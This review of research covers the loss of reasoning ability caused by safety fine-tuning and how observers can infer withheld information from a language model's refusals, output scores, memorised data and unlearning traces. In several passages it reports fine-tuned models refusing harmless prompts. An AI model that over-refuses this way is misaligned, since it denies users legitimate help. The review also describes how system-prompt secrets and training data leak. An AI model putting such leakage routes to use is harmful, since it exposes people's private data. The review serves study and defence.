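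Those figures come from testing the same weights repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs seen in Tülu 3. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, found that changing the training seed affected scores more than any change of data or method it tested. It estimates that detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40. Results may vary less between runs of safety training, but a loss of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence that the training reduced general ability.

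### How much reasoning models lost

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) focused on this loss in reasoning models. Their main test used s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen's 32B instruction-tuned model with added reasoning training. They fine-tuned all its weights on 1,000 safety examples in five passes. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, a sample from SafeChain, a DeepSeek model reasons at length about each harmful request before answering.

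| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the average score by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered it by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of harmful questions. The drop with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance. The drop with SafeChain is less certain, because the 10-point fall on AIME represents only three problems.

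Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but one of their models lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. On LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built from the same Qwen model, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8.1 points, while the rate of harmful answers barely changed (29.5% before, 30.5% after). Their study tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much reasoning ability reinforcement learning would have removed.

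The measured loss also varies between studies of the same model. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same settings. The model's MATH500 score fell by 18.2 points, compared with 42.8 in the earlier study. The gap must come from differences in the test, the training run or both.

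### Why safety examples might disturb reasoning

The leading explanation is that the safety examples differ in style from the model's own output. If people or another model wrote the examples, the target model assigns low probability to many tokens because of their phrasing, even where the content is unremarkable. Supervised fine-tuning pushes hardest on unlikely tokens, so training changes the weights a great deal to imitate a different style, and mathematical reasoning depends on the same weights.

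Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of DeepSeek's 32B reasoning model by only 1.0 point. Huang and colleagues suggested that the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so their style was familiar. However, the 32B model's rate of harmful answers also fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it may just have learned less from the examples.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on the smaller s1.1-7B. As they added more DirectRefusal examples, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then fixed the number of examples at 600 and had the model rewrite a growing share of them in its own words. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

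This is good evidence that the text of the examples matters, but it doesn't isolate style. DirectRefusal also teaches the model to stop thinking after one sentence, and a rewrite by a reasoning model is probably longer. Having a different model write equally long rewrites would separate the effect of style from that of length. The similarity scores don't isolate style either, because a model that refuses algebra problems will score badly on both similarity and accuracy.

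Refusals probably account for some of the measured loss of ability. Xie and colleagues attribute the low word overlap to models repeating safety phrases from their training data, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman saw fully fine-tuned models refuse coding problems. A model that refuses to solve an equation may still be able to solve it. But refusals can't account for all of the loss. After training on R1-ACT, a dataset that also contains harmless requests, s1.1-7B answered 81.2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, yet its average reasoning score was 21.1%. Researchers should therefore sort wrong answers into refusals, unfinished answers and mistakes before concluding that a model has lost ability.

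### Rewriting the examples

Xie and colleagues' remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has three steps:

1. Give the target model the reasoning from a safety example and ask it to express this in its own words. Do the same separately for the answer.
2. Reject rewrites that run past 5,000 tokens or comment on the rewriting task, and keep the original text in those cases.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.

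Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts. After training on each of three datasets, with and without rewriting, it scored as follows:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
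| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss on DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but little of it on STAR-1, whose examples contain longer reasoning based on written policies. Even the best result was 9.1 points below the original model. On s1.1-32B, rewriting reduced the loss from 21.4 points to 8.3, while the safety score fell from 97.0% to 93.9%.

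These numbers are hard to interpret because the test limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which doesn't reason at length, scored 57.4%. Two of the six safety-trained versions scored below 10%, which is worse than guessing. Many of their answers were probably missing or unreadable to the grader, so a longer limit might considerably reduce the measured loss of ability.

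### Training on the model's own answers

A model can write its own training examples instead of learning from rewritten outside ones. *ThinkSafe* (2026) gives the model harmful requests with an added instruction to refuse, keeps the answers that a safety classifier accepts, and fine-tunes the model on the requests and those answers with the instruction removed. This should remove much of the difference in style between the examples and the model's own writing. But the examples stay fixed while the model changes during training, so they gradually become less typical of what it would write.

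Fu and colleagues argue that this second mismatch also contributes to the tax. Their alternative, on-policy self-distillation, trains the model on answers it writes during training:

1. Make a frozen copy of the model and put a safety instruction in the copy's prompt.
2. Have the model in training answer the same request without that instruction.
3. At each token of its answer, measure the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and adjust the model in training towards the copy.
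4. For harmless requests, give the copy an instruction to be helpful instead.

The adjustment is small where the two models already agree. The method depends on a good safety instruction, so Fu and colleagues tried 30 and chose the one that most often changed the frozen copy's answer from unsafe to safe.

The researchers compared the method with training on SafeChain and on examples the model wrote itself, in the style of ThinkSafe. The table gives average scores on five mathematics, science and coding tests.

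| Model | Before | SafeChain | Self-written examples | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

General ability fell by an average of 4.5 points with SafeChain, 3.5 with self-written examples and 0.4 with on-policy training. On-policy training also had the best combined score for safety and over-refusal on all five models.

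However, the 0.4 combines a loss in mathematics with a gain in coding. On-policy training lowered the average score on GSM8K by 2.4 points and on MATH500 by 3.7, and every model scored lower on both. A rise of 3.4 points on HumanEval, a coding test, offset most of the loss. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the models to program, so the rise may come from a change in how they format or finish their answers. HumanEval also accounts for much of on-policy training's advantage over self-written examples, which was 8.7 points on that test, compared with 0.9 on GSM8K and 1.5 on MATH500.

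The two methods differed in their safety instructions as well as in whether the answers were on-policy, and only the on-policy method's instructions came from the search. Ability tests also miss some side effects, such as refusals of harmless prompts. On one set of these prompts, Qwen3-1.7B refused none before training, 20.8% after on-policy training, and 7.6% after training on self-written examples.

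Experiments outside safety training also suggest that on-policy training does less damage. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. Many models can solve a new task equally well, and reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the starting model. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting.

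*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but its correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A small divergence on safety prompts is therefore encouraging, but it can't replace a test of mathematics or coding.

### Changing fewer weights

Another remedy keeps the outside examples and limits what training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it:

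W′ = W + (α/r) BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions the update can have, and α scales it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 update learns 8,192.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried LoRA because full fine-tuning on refusals changed the weights in many directions, although earlier research suggested that only a few directions control refusal. They trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7B, 8B and 14B parameters, on the DirectRefusal dataset. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the originals. Some scores fell slightly, such as the 14B model's in coding, and some of the 7B model's rose. A rank of 1 was enough, and updating only the middle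 third of the layers worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

Their theory explains when this should work. In a simplified linear model, the error on the original task after LoRA training is at most about

C × (surplus rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the original task)

where C is the error of a model that always outputs zero, the surplus is any rank beyond what the new task needs, and the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the original ability is spread over. With a surplus of 3, the bound is 2.5% of C for a dimension of 118.5 and 19% for a dimension of 15.5. Reasoning is plausibly spread over many directions, so it should tolerate a small update well.

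The theory assumes that the old and new tasks use separate directions, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute for safety in real networks. In line with one of the theory's predictions, LoRA gave a poor balance of safety and usefulness on a 1.5B model without reasoning training, where the ability at risk was following simple instructions. But that model was much smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

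Two features of the experiments may make LoRA look better than it is. Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved a checkpoint after each pass through the data and compared ranks using the checkpoints with the best test scores. They also measured safety only on harmful prompts, so a model that refused many legitimate questions about medicines would not have scored worse.

LoRA can also preserve ability only because the model learns nothing from the training. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal text with a compressed version of LoRA, reasoning barely changed (58.0%), but the safety score also stayed at its starting value of 38.3%. With rewritten text, the safety score rose to 98.7% and reasoning to 59.2%. Their learning rate was a fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's, which may be why the original text had so little effect.

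### A comparison from August 2026

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their own method, AdvSafe, has a stronger model explain how a deceptive prompt hides its purpose and then refuse the prompt. They trained the 7B model on 1,000 such explanations. The last column below leaves out AIME, which has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average.

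| Training | Average of five tests | Change | Change without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.73% | – | – |
| DirectRefusal | 59.86% | −4.87 | −6.92 |
| STAR-1 | 57.40% | −7.33 | −5.00 |
| SafePath | 61.66% | −3.07 | −2.17 |
| Self-written examples | 62.34% | −2.39 | −2.15 |
| SafeChain | 62.52% | −2.21 | −1.93 |
| AdvSafe | 65.17% | +0.44 | −0.28 |

AdvSafe's gain disappears without AIME, where the model solved 17 problems instead of 16. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal also swap ranks when AIME is left out. The results are good evidence that AdvSafe reduced this model's general ability only a little, if at all, but not that it improved the model or that STAR-1 is the most damaging method.

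DirectRefusal's loss of 4.87 points is also far below the 30.9 that Huang and colleagues measured and the 39.3 in Xie and colleagues' main test. Shen and colleagues trained every method with LoRA, so their baselines already included one of the remedies. Because they used rank 16, their result doesn't contradict the better results at rank 1. But DirectRefusal still lowered the GPQA score by 13.1 points, which shows that LoRA alone doesn't guarantee a negligible loss.

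Researchers choose the baselines, benchmarks and training settings in their own papers, and they usually know their own method best. Self-written examples did well in *ThinkSafe* but did worse than the new method in each of the two later comparisons. An outside group that tuned every method with equal effort would produce a more reliable ranking.

AdvSafe's results on other models give the mismatch explanation some support. The teacher model that wrote AdvSafe's explanations was a DeepSeek model. AdvSafe raised the average score of DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model by 2.7 points but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's by 3.1 and Qwen3-0.6B's by 6.1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models had more trouble adapting to the teacher's style. Size seems to matter too, because the average scores of the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models fell little or not at all.

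### Whether a tax is unavoidable

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of general ability, and notes that the remedies it covers still leave a slight loss. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that one must come at the other's expense. On this view, whether safety fine-tuning reduces general ability depends on the particular training method.

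The evidence favours the view that the loss of general ability depends on the training recipe, including the choice of model. In Fu and colleagues' tests, training Qwen3-8B on examples it had generated itself cut its harmful answers from 27.3% to 1.1%. Its general ability score fell by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, but the same recipe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 7.4 points. Tülu 3's scores in other areas hardly changed when its developers left out the safety data. Even Huang and colleagues, who call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, limit that claim to safety training that comes after reasoning training.

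These results don't prove that safety fine-tuning can be done without any loss of ability. A handful of benchmarks can miss a loss in areas such as translation or long conversations. Some losses are also deliberate, such as a model's refusal to write abusive messages for training a filter, and mathematics tests don't measure them.

### Choosing a recipe

**When to add safety data.** A developer who controls the whole training process, unlike someone adapting a finished reasoning model, can mix safety examples with general ones, as Tülu 3's developers did, or add safety data earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to existing training data and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. Both approaches appear to preserve general ability better than Huang and colleagues' separate safety stage, but none of the studies cited here compares them in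 a matched experiment.

If the model can already refuse well when instructed to, its own answers are a sensible first choice for training examples. *ThinkSafe* warns that this method may fail on a base model that has had no safety training. Having the model rewrite outside examples is a reasonable alternative because those answers are already safe, but the model must be able to rewrite them without losing their content.

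On-policy training has better average results than training on fixed examples, especially on small models, but the model has to generate new answers throughout training. On Qwen3-0.6B, *ThinkSafe* came close to on-policy results in much less time. For a model of 8B parameters or more, the small difference in mathematics results may not justify the extra computation.

Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten examples raised s1.1-7B's safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the models then answered only 30% to 52% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, compared with 100% before. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, the model answered 81.2% of these prompts, compared with 43.8% after training on ten harmful examples from it. Reducing the number of refusals in the training data is therefore no substitute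 for including legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about paracetamol. The training answers to these questions can be full answers or safe completions, depending on the policy.

**How many weights to change.** A rank-1 update takes little enough compute to try first on a reasoning model. The evidence for it is weaker on other models, and the developer should check that the safety score has improved.

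Whatever the training recipe, it helps to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, and to test the model on the same problems before and after training. If the model solves b problems only before safety training and c only after it, out of n, the change in score is (c − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. With 500 problems, 30 lost and 20 gained, the score falls by 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the loss could be chance. With 5,000 problems and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.45 points and the loss would be clear, at least for that training run.

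## Judging what an observer can infer

A model can decline every harmful request and still give away something its developer meant to keep hidden. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to compare what an observer believed before seeing the model's outputs with what they believe afterwards. An outsider may want to learn any of four things:

| What the observer wants to learn | Example | Where the information is |
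|---|---|---|
| Withheld knowledge | The answer to a question the model declines | The weights |
| Restricted topics | Whether the developer trained the model to avoid a subject | The pattern of refusals |
| A training record | Whether someone's email was in the training text | The weights |
| A confidential value | A patient's name in the system prompt | The prompt |

Each kind of information needs its own test, because protecting one kind can leave another unprotected or even expose it. A refusal to name a dose hides the dose but suggests that the developer restricted the topic. Deleting a patient's name from the prompt stops the model from leaking it from the prompt, but has no effect on names the model memorised in training.

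### Leakage as a change in belief

Information leakage is how much an observer's belief about something withheld improves after they see the model's outputs. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure it as

leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability the observer gave to the correct hidden answer at the start and p₁ is the probability they give it at the end. If the belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9 = 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9 = 0.02 nats.

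The logarithm alone would give the same score in both cases, 2.20 nats, because both beliefs rose ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief gives a higher score to the case where the observer is now fairly sure of the answer than to the one where the observer still has almost no idea.

The formula is one term of the KL divergence of the observer's final beliefs from their initial ones, the term for the answer that should stay hidden. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the other terms because the full divergence is large when an observer becomes certain of a harmless wrong answer, even though nothing has leaked. The measure can be negative. For example, an output that lowers the belief in the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.2 has a leakage of −0.18 nats.

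How much an output leaks depends on what the observer already knows. An observer whose probability for the right answer rises from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only about 0.1 nats, so the same output can leak much more to a beginner than to an expert. In a multiple-choice test, a second language model can play the observer, and the researcher compares the probability it gives to the correct option with and without the outputs. The result then depends partly on which model is used.

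The leakage from individual replies also doesn't sum to the leakage over a whole conversation. Suppose one reply raises the observer's belief from 0.001 to 0.009 and another raises it from 0.009 to 0.081. Scored separately, the replies leak 0.02 and 0.18 nats, for a total of 0.20, but scored together they leak 0.36. A researcher should therefore compare the observer's belief before the conversation with the belief after it.

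### Why limiting leakage limits usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a firm limit on leakage restricts how useful a model can be. Their simplest example is a mechanism that withholds answers at random. It passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, with

t = min(ε / L, 1)

where ε is the largest leakage the provider will accept and L is the worst expected leakage without the mechanism. If L is 0.8 nats and ε is 0.2, t is 0.25. Users with legitimate reasons to ask then get an answer a quarter of the time. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the usefulness of the model on those questions falls to a quarter too.

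Repeated questions make this much worse. If the leakages from separate questions add, a total limit of 0.2 nats across ten questions allows 0.02 nats for each, so the mechanism would answer one time in 40. When the replies depend on one another, the bound on the total has an extra term, and the provider may have to answer even less often.

The guarantee holds only if an empty reply reveals nothing about the hidden answer. That is plausible here because the mechanism withholds answers at random. A safety-tuned model's refusals depend on what the prompt contains, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

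A more general theorem covers any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε. It measures usefulness as the information a legitimate user gains about their own question, and shows that

usefulness ≤ ε + min [H(legitimate answer | harmful answer) + G]

H is how uncertain someone who knew the harmful answer would still be about the legitimate one. G is how much a malicious user learns from the reply about permitted answers to the harmful question. The minimum runs over every harmful question on the provider's list and every set of initial beliefs the provider allows for.

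Suppose a nurse and a poisoner both want to know what dose of paracetamol damages the liver. Their questions have the same answer, so H is zero, and the nurse can learn little more than ε unless the reply conveys something permitted. If the nurse wants to know how to treat an overdose, knowing the harmful dose answers little of that question, so H is larger and the limit on what the nurse can learn is looser. One closely related harmful question on the list is enough to tighten that limit.

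The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the provider can list the harmful questions, say which answers count as harmful, and describe what malicious users might already believe. The limit applies to average leakage, so a rare reply could still reveal a lot. Usefulness counts only information, so it excludes help such as rewriting a letter in a kinder tone. The mechanism takes only the question and the model's answer as input. If a provider can verify that the person asking is a nurse, it can apply a different limit to that person, which changes the trade-off.

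Glukhov and colleagues conclude that effective defences inevitably make a model less useful to legitimate users, which is right for questions where H is close to zero. But the theorem gives an upper limit on usefulness, and a real model may be well below it. Anthropic's newer model refused harmless requests less often than its predecessor on claude.ai without giving more harmful answers, which suggests that some refusals make a model less useful without reducing leakage.

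*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit for representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input. The paper examines whether someone can share a representation that is useful for one task, such as confirming a person's identity from a photograph, without revealing anything else, such as the person's race.

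Some leakage is unavoidable because the result of the task itself reveals confidential information. If an assistant calculates a child's paracetamol dose from a confidential body weight, anyone who knows the dosing rule can work out the weight from the dose. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage and require only that the representation reveal no more than the result does.

Even that is impossible in many cases. Usefulness is the logarithm of the improvement in accuracy over guessing the most common result. Extra leakage is the logarithm of the improvement over the best guess from the result alone. If every result has some chance of being correct for every input, extra leakage is at least as large as usefulness. A representation that doubles accuracy on the task will therefore at least double an observer's accuracy on some other attribute.

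The condition is realistic when the correct label is uncertain, such as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. It fails when the input fully determines the result, as in the dose calculation, where the assistant can share the dose with no extra leakage.

The theorem doesn't identify which attribute leaks, and the attribute could be trivial. It also concerns representations, so it applies most directly to a service that shares embeddings or scores. A written reply can contain far less information than the representations used to generate it.

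### Refusals that contain the secret

A refusal can disclose a secret by quoting it. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied models that handle certificates of origin, trade documents that name the exporter, producer and recipient of the goods. The prompt contained these names and an instruction to protect them. They gave nine model configurations 20 tasks designed to draw the names out, and repeated each task five times.

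The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of the 895 valid trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while declining the request, and in the other 25 it complied. A test that only sorted answers into refusals and compliance would have missed the 27 leaks in refusals.

The overall rate of 5.8% is a poor estimate for any one model. Three of the nine configurations never leaked, and most of the leaks came from a few of the others. In a related experiment with live models, a small open model, Qwen3 8B, leaked a protected value in 47 of 60 such tasks, while the other eight configurations together leaked in 9 of 159. Models also gave an unrequested protected value in 5 of 220 answers to ordinary requests.

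Lee and Lee compared the written instruction with a program that removes the protected fields from a document before the model sees it. Over 105 test documents, the protected values reached the model every time with the instruction alone and never with the program. Zero failures in 105 documents is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5%. When they ran live models on the program's output, none of the 439 answers leaked a protected value, and the models completed ordinary tasks as often as before.

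However, the program works only on labelled fields. In seven further cases that the researchers could score, the value was elsewhere, such as in a free-text remark, and it reached the model every time. Real trade documents contain many remarks and scanned pages, and nobody has measured how often names appear in them. Removing a value before the model reads it is still the stronger protection where possible, because it doesn't depend on how well the model follows an instruction.

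### Scores that remain after a model withholds

Some services return a score for every option as well as the model's choice. *TUPLE-Bench* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those scores reveal what the model withholds. Its invented cases involve deliveries, equipment repair and computer support. In a typical case, a dispatcher may know that a parcel was late but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a sorting backlog.

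In the first test, the researchers gave each model 16 possible causes and an option to withhold, and instructed it to withhold. They counted the true cause as recovered if the model chose it, or if the model withheld but scored it above the other 15. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Chose to withhold | Cause recovered when it withheld | Cause recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|
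| Sage | 98.96% | 98.25% | 98.26% |
| Mercury Decide | 97.92% | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| JevK5 | 92.57% | 91.22% | 91.88% |
| Clef-flash | 32.29% | 87.53% | 93.68% |
| OpenJev | 0.00% | – | 96.94% |

If we look only at their choices, Sage followed the instruction almost perfectly and OpenJev did not follow it at all. But an observer who could see all the scores would have identified the cause about equally often from either one. An observer who started out thinking the 16 causes were equally likely and became 98% sure of the right one would have gained 2.70 nats of information.

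The first test may overstate the problem, because listing the causes as options practically prompts the model to score them. In the second test, the model chose only among broad categories that the dispatcher was allowed to know. A separate program then tried to tell which of two possible causes lay behind each case, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Depending on the model, the program was right 51.0% to 57.6% of the time when given only the chosen category, and 62.9% to 75.4% when given all the scores.

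The scores also lowered the cost of later decisions, such as where to send a claim, in all 27 combinations of model and task, by between 9.5% and 75.7%. The separate confidence figure that some services add was harder to justify, because it tended to increase leakage and sometimes raised the cost of decisions. A provider should therefore decide field by field what to release.

The proposed defence replaces each set of scores with a standard set that leads to the same decisions. Many different cases then produce the same output, so their causes are harder to tell apart. The researchers report that this reduced recovery of the causes without changing the quality of the specified decisions. The guarantee covers only those decisions. When no standard set fits, the service releases the original scores.

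These were specialised decision models working on synthetic cases, so the percentages don't transfer to chatbots, but the distinction between a model's choice and its full probability distribution does. Instructions or training can change which option comes first without changing the order of the others, and anyone who can read the probabilities can see that order.

### Memorised personal data after further training

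A model that rarely reveals personal data may still have memorised it. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether three instruction-tuned models could reproduce the email addresses of 200 employees from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They chose employees whose addresses couldn't be guessed from their names. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on a dataset of 1,052 short factual questions that contained no email addresses, and tested them again. In the table, recall is the share of the 200 addresses that a model reproduced exactly within ten attempts.

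| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

DeepSeek reproduced 31 of the addresses before the training and 74 after it, but its refusal rate didn't change, so a developer who monitored only refusals would have missed the increase.

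Rewarding the recall of obscure facts most likely made other obscure facts easier to recall as well. The models weren't just guessing more. Recall of the addresses of 100 invented employees stayed at zero throughout, and when the researchers asked DeepSeek to list any addresses it knew, 82.0% of those it gave were genuine before training and 82.2% afterwards.

The paper's claim that its training data contains no personal information of any kind is too strong, because its example of a training question asks for a person's birthday. The answers came from Wikipedia, so they were public, but practice at recalling details about little-known people is closer to recalling their email addresses than practice at something like algebra would be.

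The figures after training also come from the checkpoint where recall peaked, so they are at the high end of what the training produced. The training had no KL penalty, which might have reduced the effect. The study covers one company's emails and one kind of personal data. It includes no base models, so it can't show how much the original safety training had reduced recall. It does show that whatever protection the models had could weaken without any change in refusals.

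Preference data can have the opposite effect. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs to a fixed set of 500 helpfulness pairs and 500 harmlessness pairs for DPO training. In each privacy pair, the preferred answer withheld an invented identifier and the rejected answer revealed it.

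On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the identifiers' average log-probability per token fell from −7.3 with no privacy pairs to −11.8, −12.6 and −31.9. Helpfulness hardly changed. In a smaller Gemma model, accuracy at preferring harmless answers fell steadily from 46.1% to 42.7% as privacy pairs increased. In the larger one, it dipped slightly and then rose to 48.9%, but results varied a lot between runs.

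The fall in log-probability is weak evidence that the training reduced memorisation. The identifiers were not in the training data of the model trained without privacy pairs, so it had not memorised them. The other models were trained on them in rejected answers, which DPO is designed to make less likely. Testing whether the effect extends to other identifiers would require some that were in none of the training data.

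They also tested whether an observer could tell which preference pairs the larger model had trained on. The table gives AUC scores, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Privacy pairs added | All pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Privacy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.795 | – |
| 269 | 0.608 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.469 |
| 538 | 0.629 | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.539 |
| 1,076 | 0.596 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.493 |

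With 1,076 privacy pairs, helpfulness and harmlessness pairs were about as easy to identify as with none, although the first column suggests that privacy pairs offer substantial protection at every level. The overall score probably fell largely because the test now included many privacy pairs, which were hard to identify. With 269 privacy pairs, the other pairs became harder to identify, but this result comes from three runs and small test sets. Anyone who reports such a score should break it down by the source of the records, because a better average does not help the person whose record is at risk.

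### Traces left by unlearning

Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge or records from a finished model. Removing information would protect it better than training the model to refuse, because the model could no longer reveal it, but in practice the information often remains. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that a small amount of fine-tuning can easily restore behaviour that unlearning appeared to have removed, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the information without erasing it.

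Unlearning can also be visible from outside. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish original models from versions that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, using either the models' text or their internal activity just before the output. It was right more than 90% of the time even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The traces were especially clear in the internal activity, which people who use a model through a website can't see, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how likely ordinary chat is to reveal unlearning.

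Knowing that a developer removed something also doesn't tell an observer what it was. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested this harder problem in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn the answer to a single question, then tried to pick that question out of five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. On their benchmark, called FUMA, the best method with access to the weights was right 99% of the time. GPT-4, using only the model's written answers, was right 22.5% of the time, which can't be distinguished from chance over about 100 models.

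An observer who started with no preference among the five would gain 1.58 nats by reaching 99% certainty, compared with 0.03 nats by reaching 22.5%. Publishing the weights accounts for nearly all the leakage in this experiment. The 99% figure also depended on storing the unlearning in LoRA layers separate from the original weights. A simpler measure that ignored this separation was right 35% to 41% of the time. Merging the layers before release might therefore reduce the leakage, but the study didn't test this.

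Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without certain records, so the new model by itself can't contain them. But *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* shows that access to the output scores of both the old and new models can expose the removed data, because the difference between the models points to what changed. A developer who removes someone's data should consider this risk before leaving the earlier version online.

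### When a refusal becomes a signal

Safety training lowers leakage when the model would otherwise have given the hidden answer. It can raise leakage when the model refuses more often because a particular secret is true. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant has a confidential note in its prompt saying whether a customer has a history of overdose, and an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that it does. The assistant refuses a question about painkillers 80% of the time if the note says yes and 10% of the time if it says no. After a refusal, the observer's belief becomes

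(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47

The assistant never mentioned the note, but its refusal still gave the observer 0.73 nats of information. An answer would have lowered the observer's belief to 0.02. If the assistant refused equally often in both cases, a refusal would have left the belief at 0.1.

Real models do sometimes behave like this assistant. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), whether the model refused depended on the secret itself in two of the three models tested. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its prompt, its harmless outputs contain some information about the secret. The paper concludes that safety training and output filters aren't enough to protect such secrets. Refusal patterns can also reveal most of a list of restricted topics. Rager, Wendler and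 colleagues showed this in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) using Tülu 3, whose list is public.

How much these signals matter depends on what is hidden. When a model withholds knowledge, a refusal usually reveals only that the topic is restricted. Someone who is refused a dangerous recipe is no closer to knowing it. Revealing the restricted topics may even be desirable, since users and regulators have good reasons to know what a model won't discuss, including the political subjects on which models differ by country.

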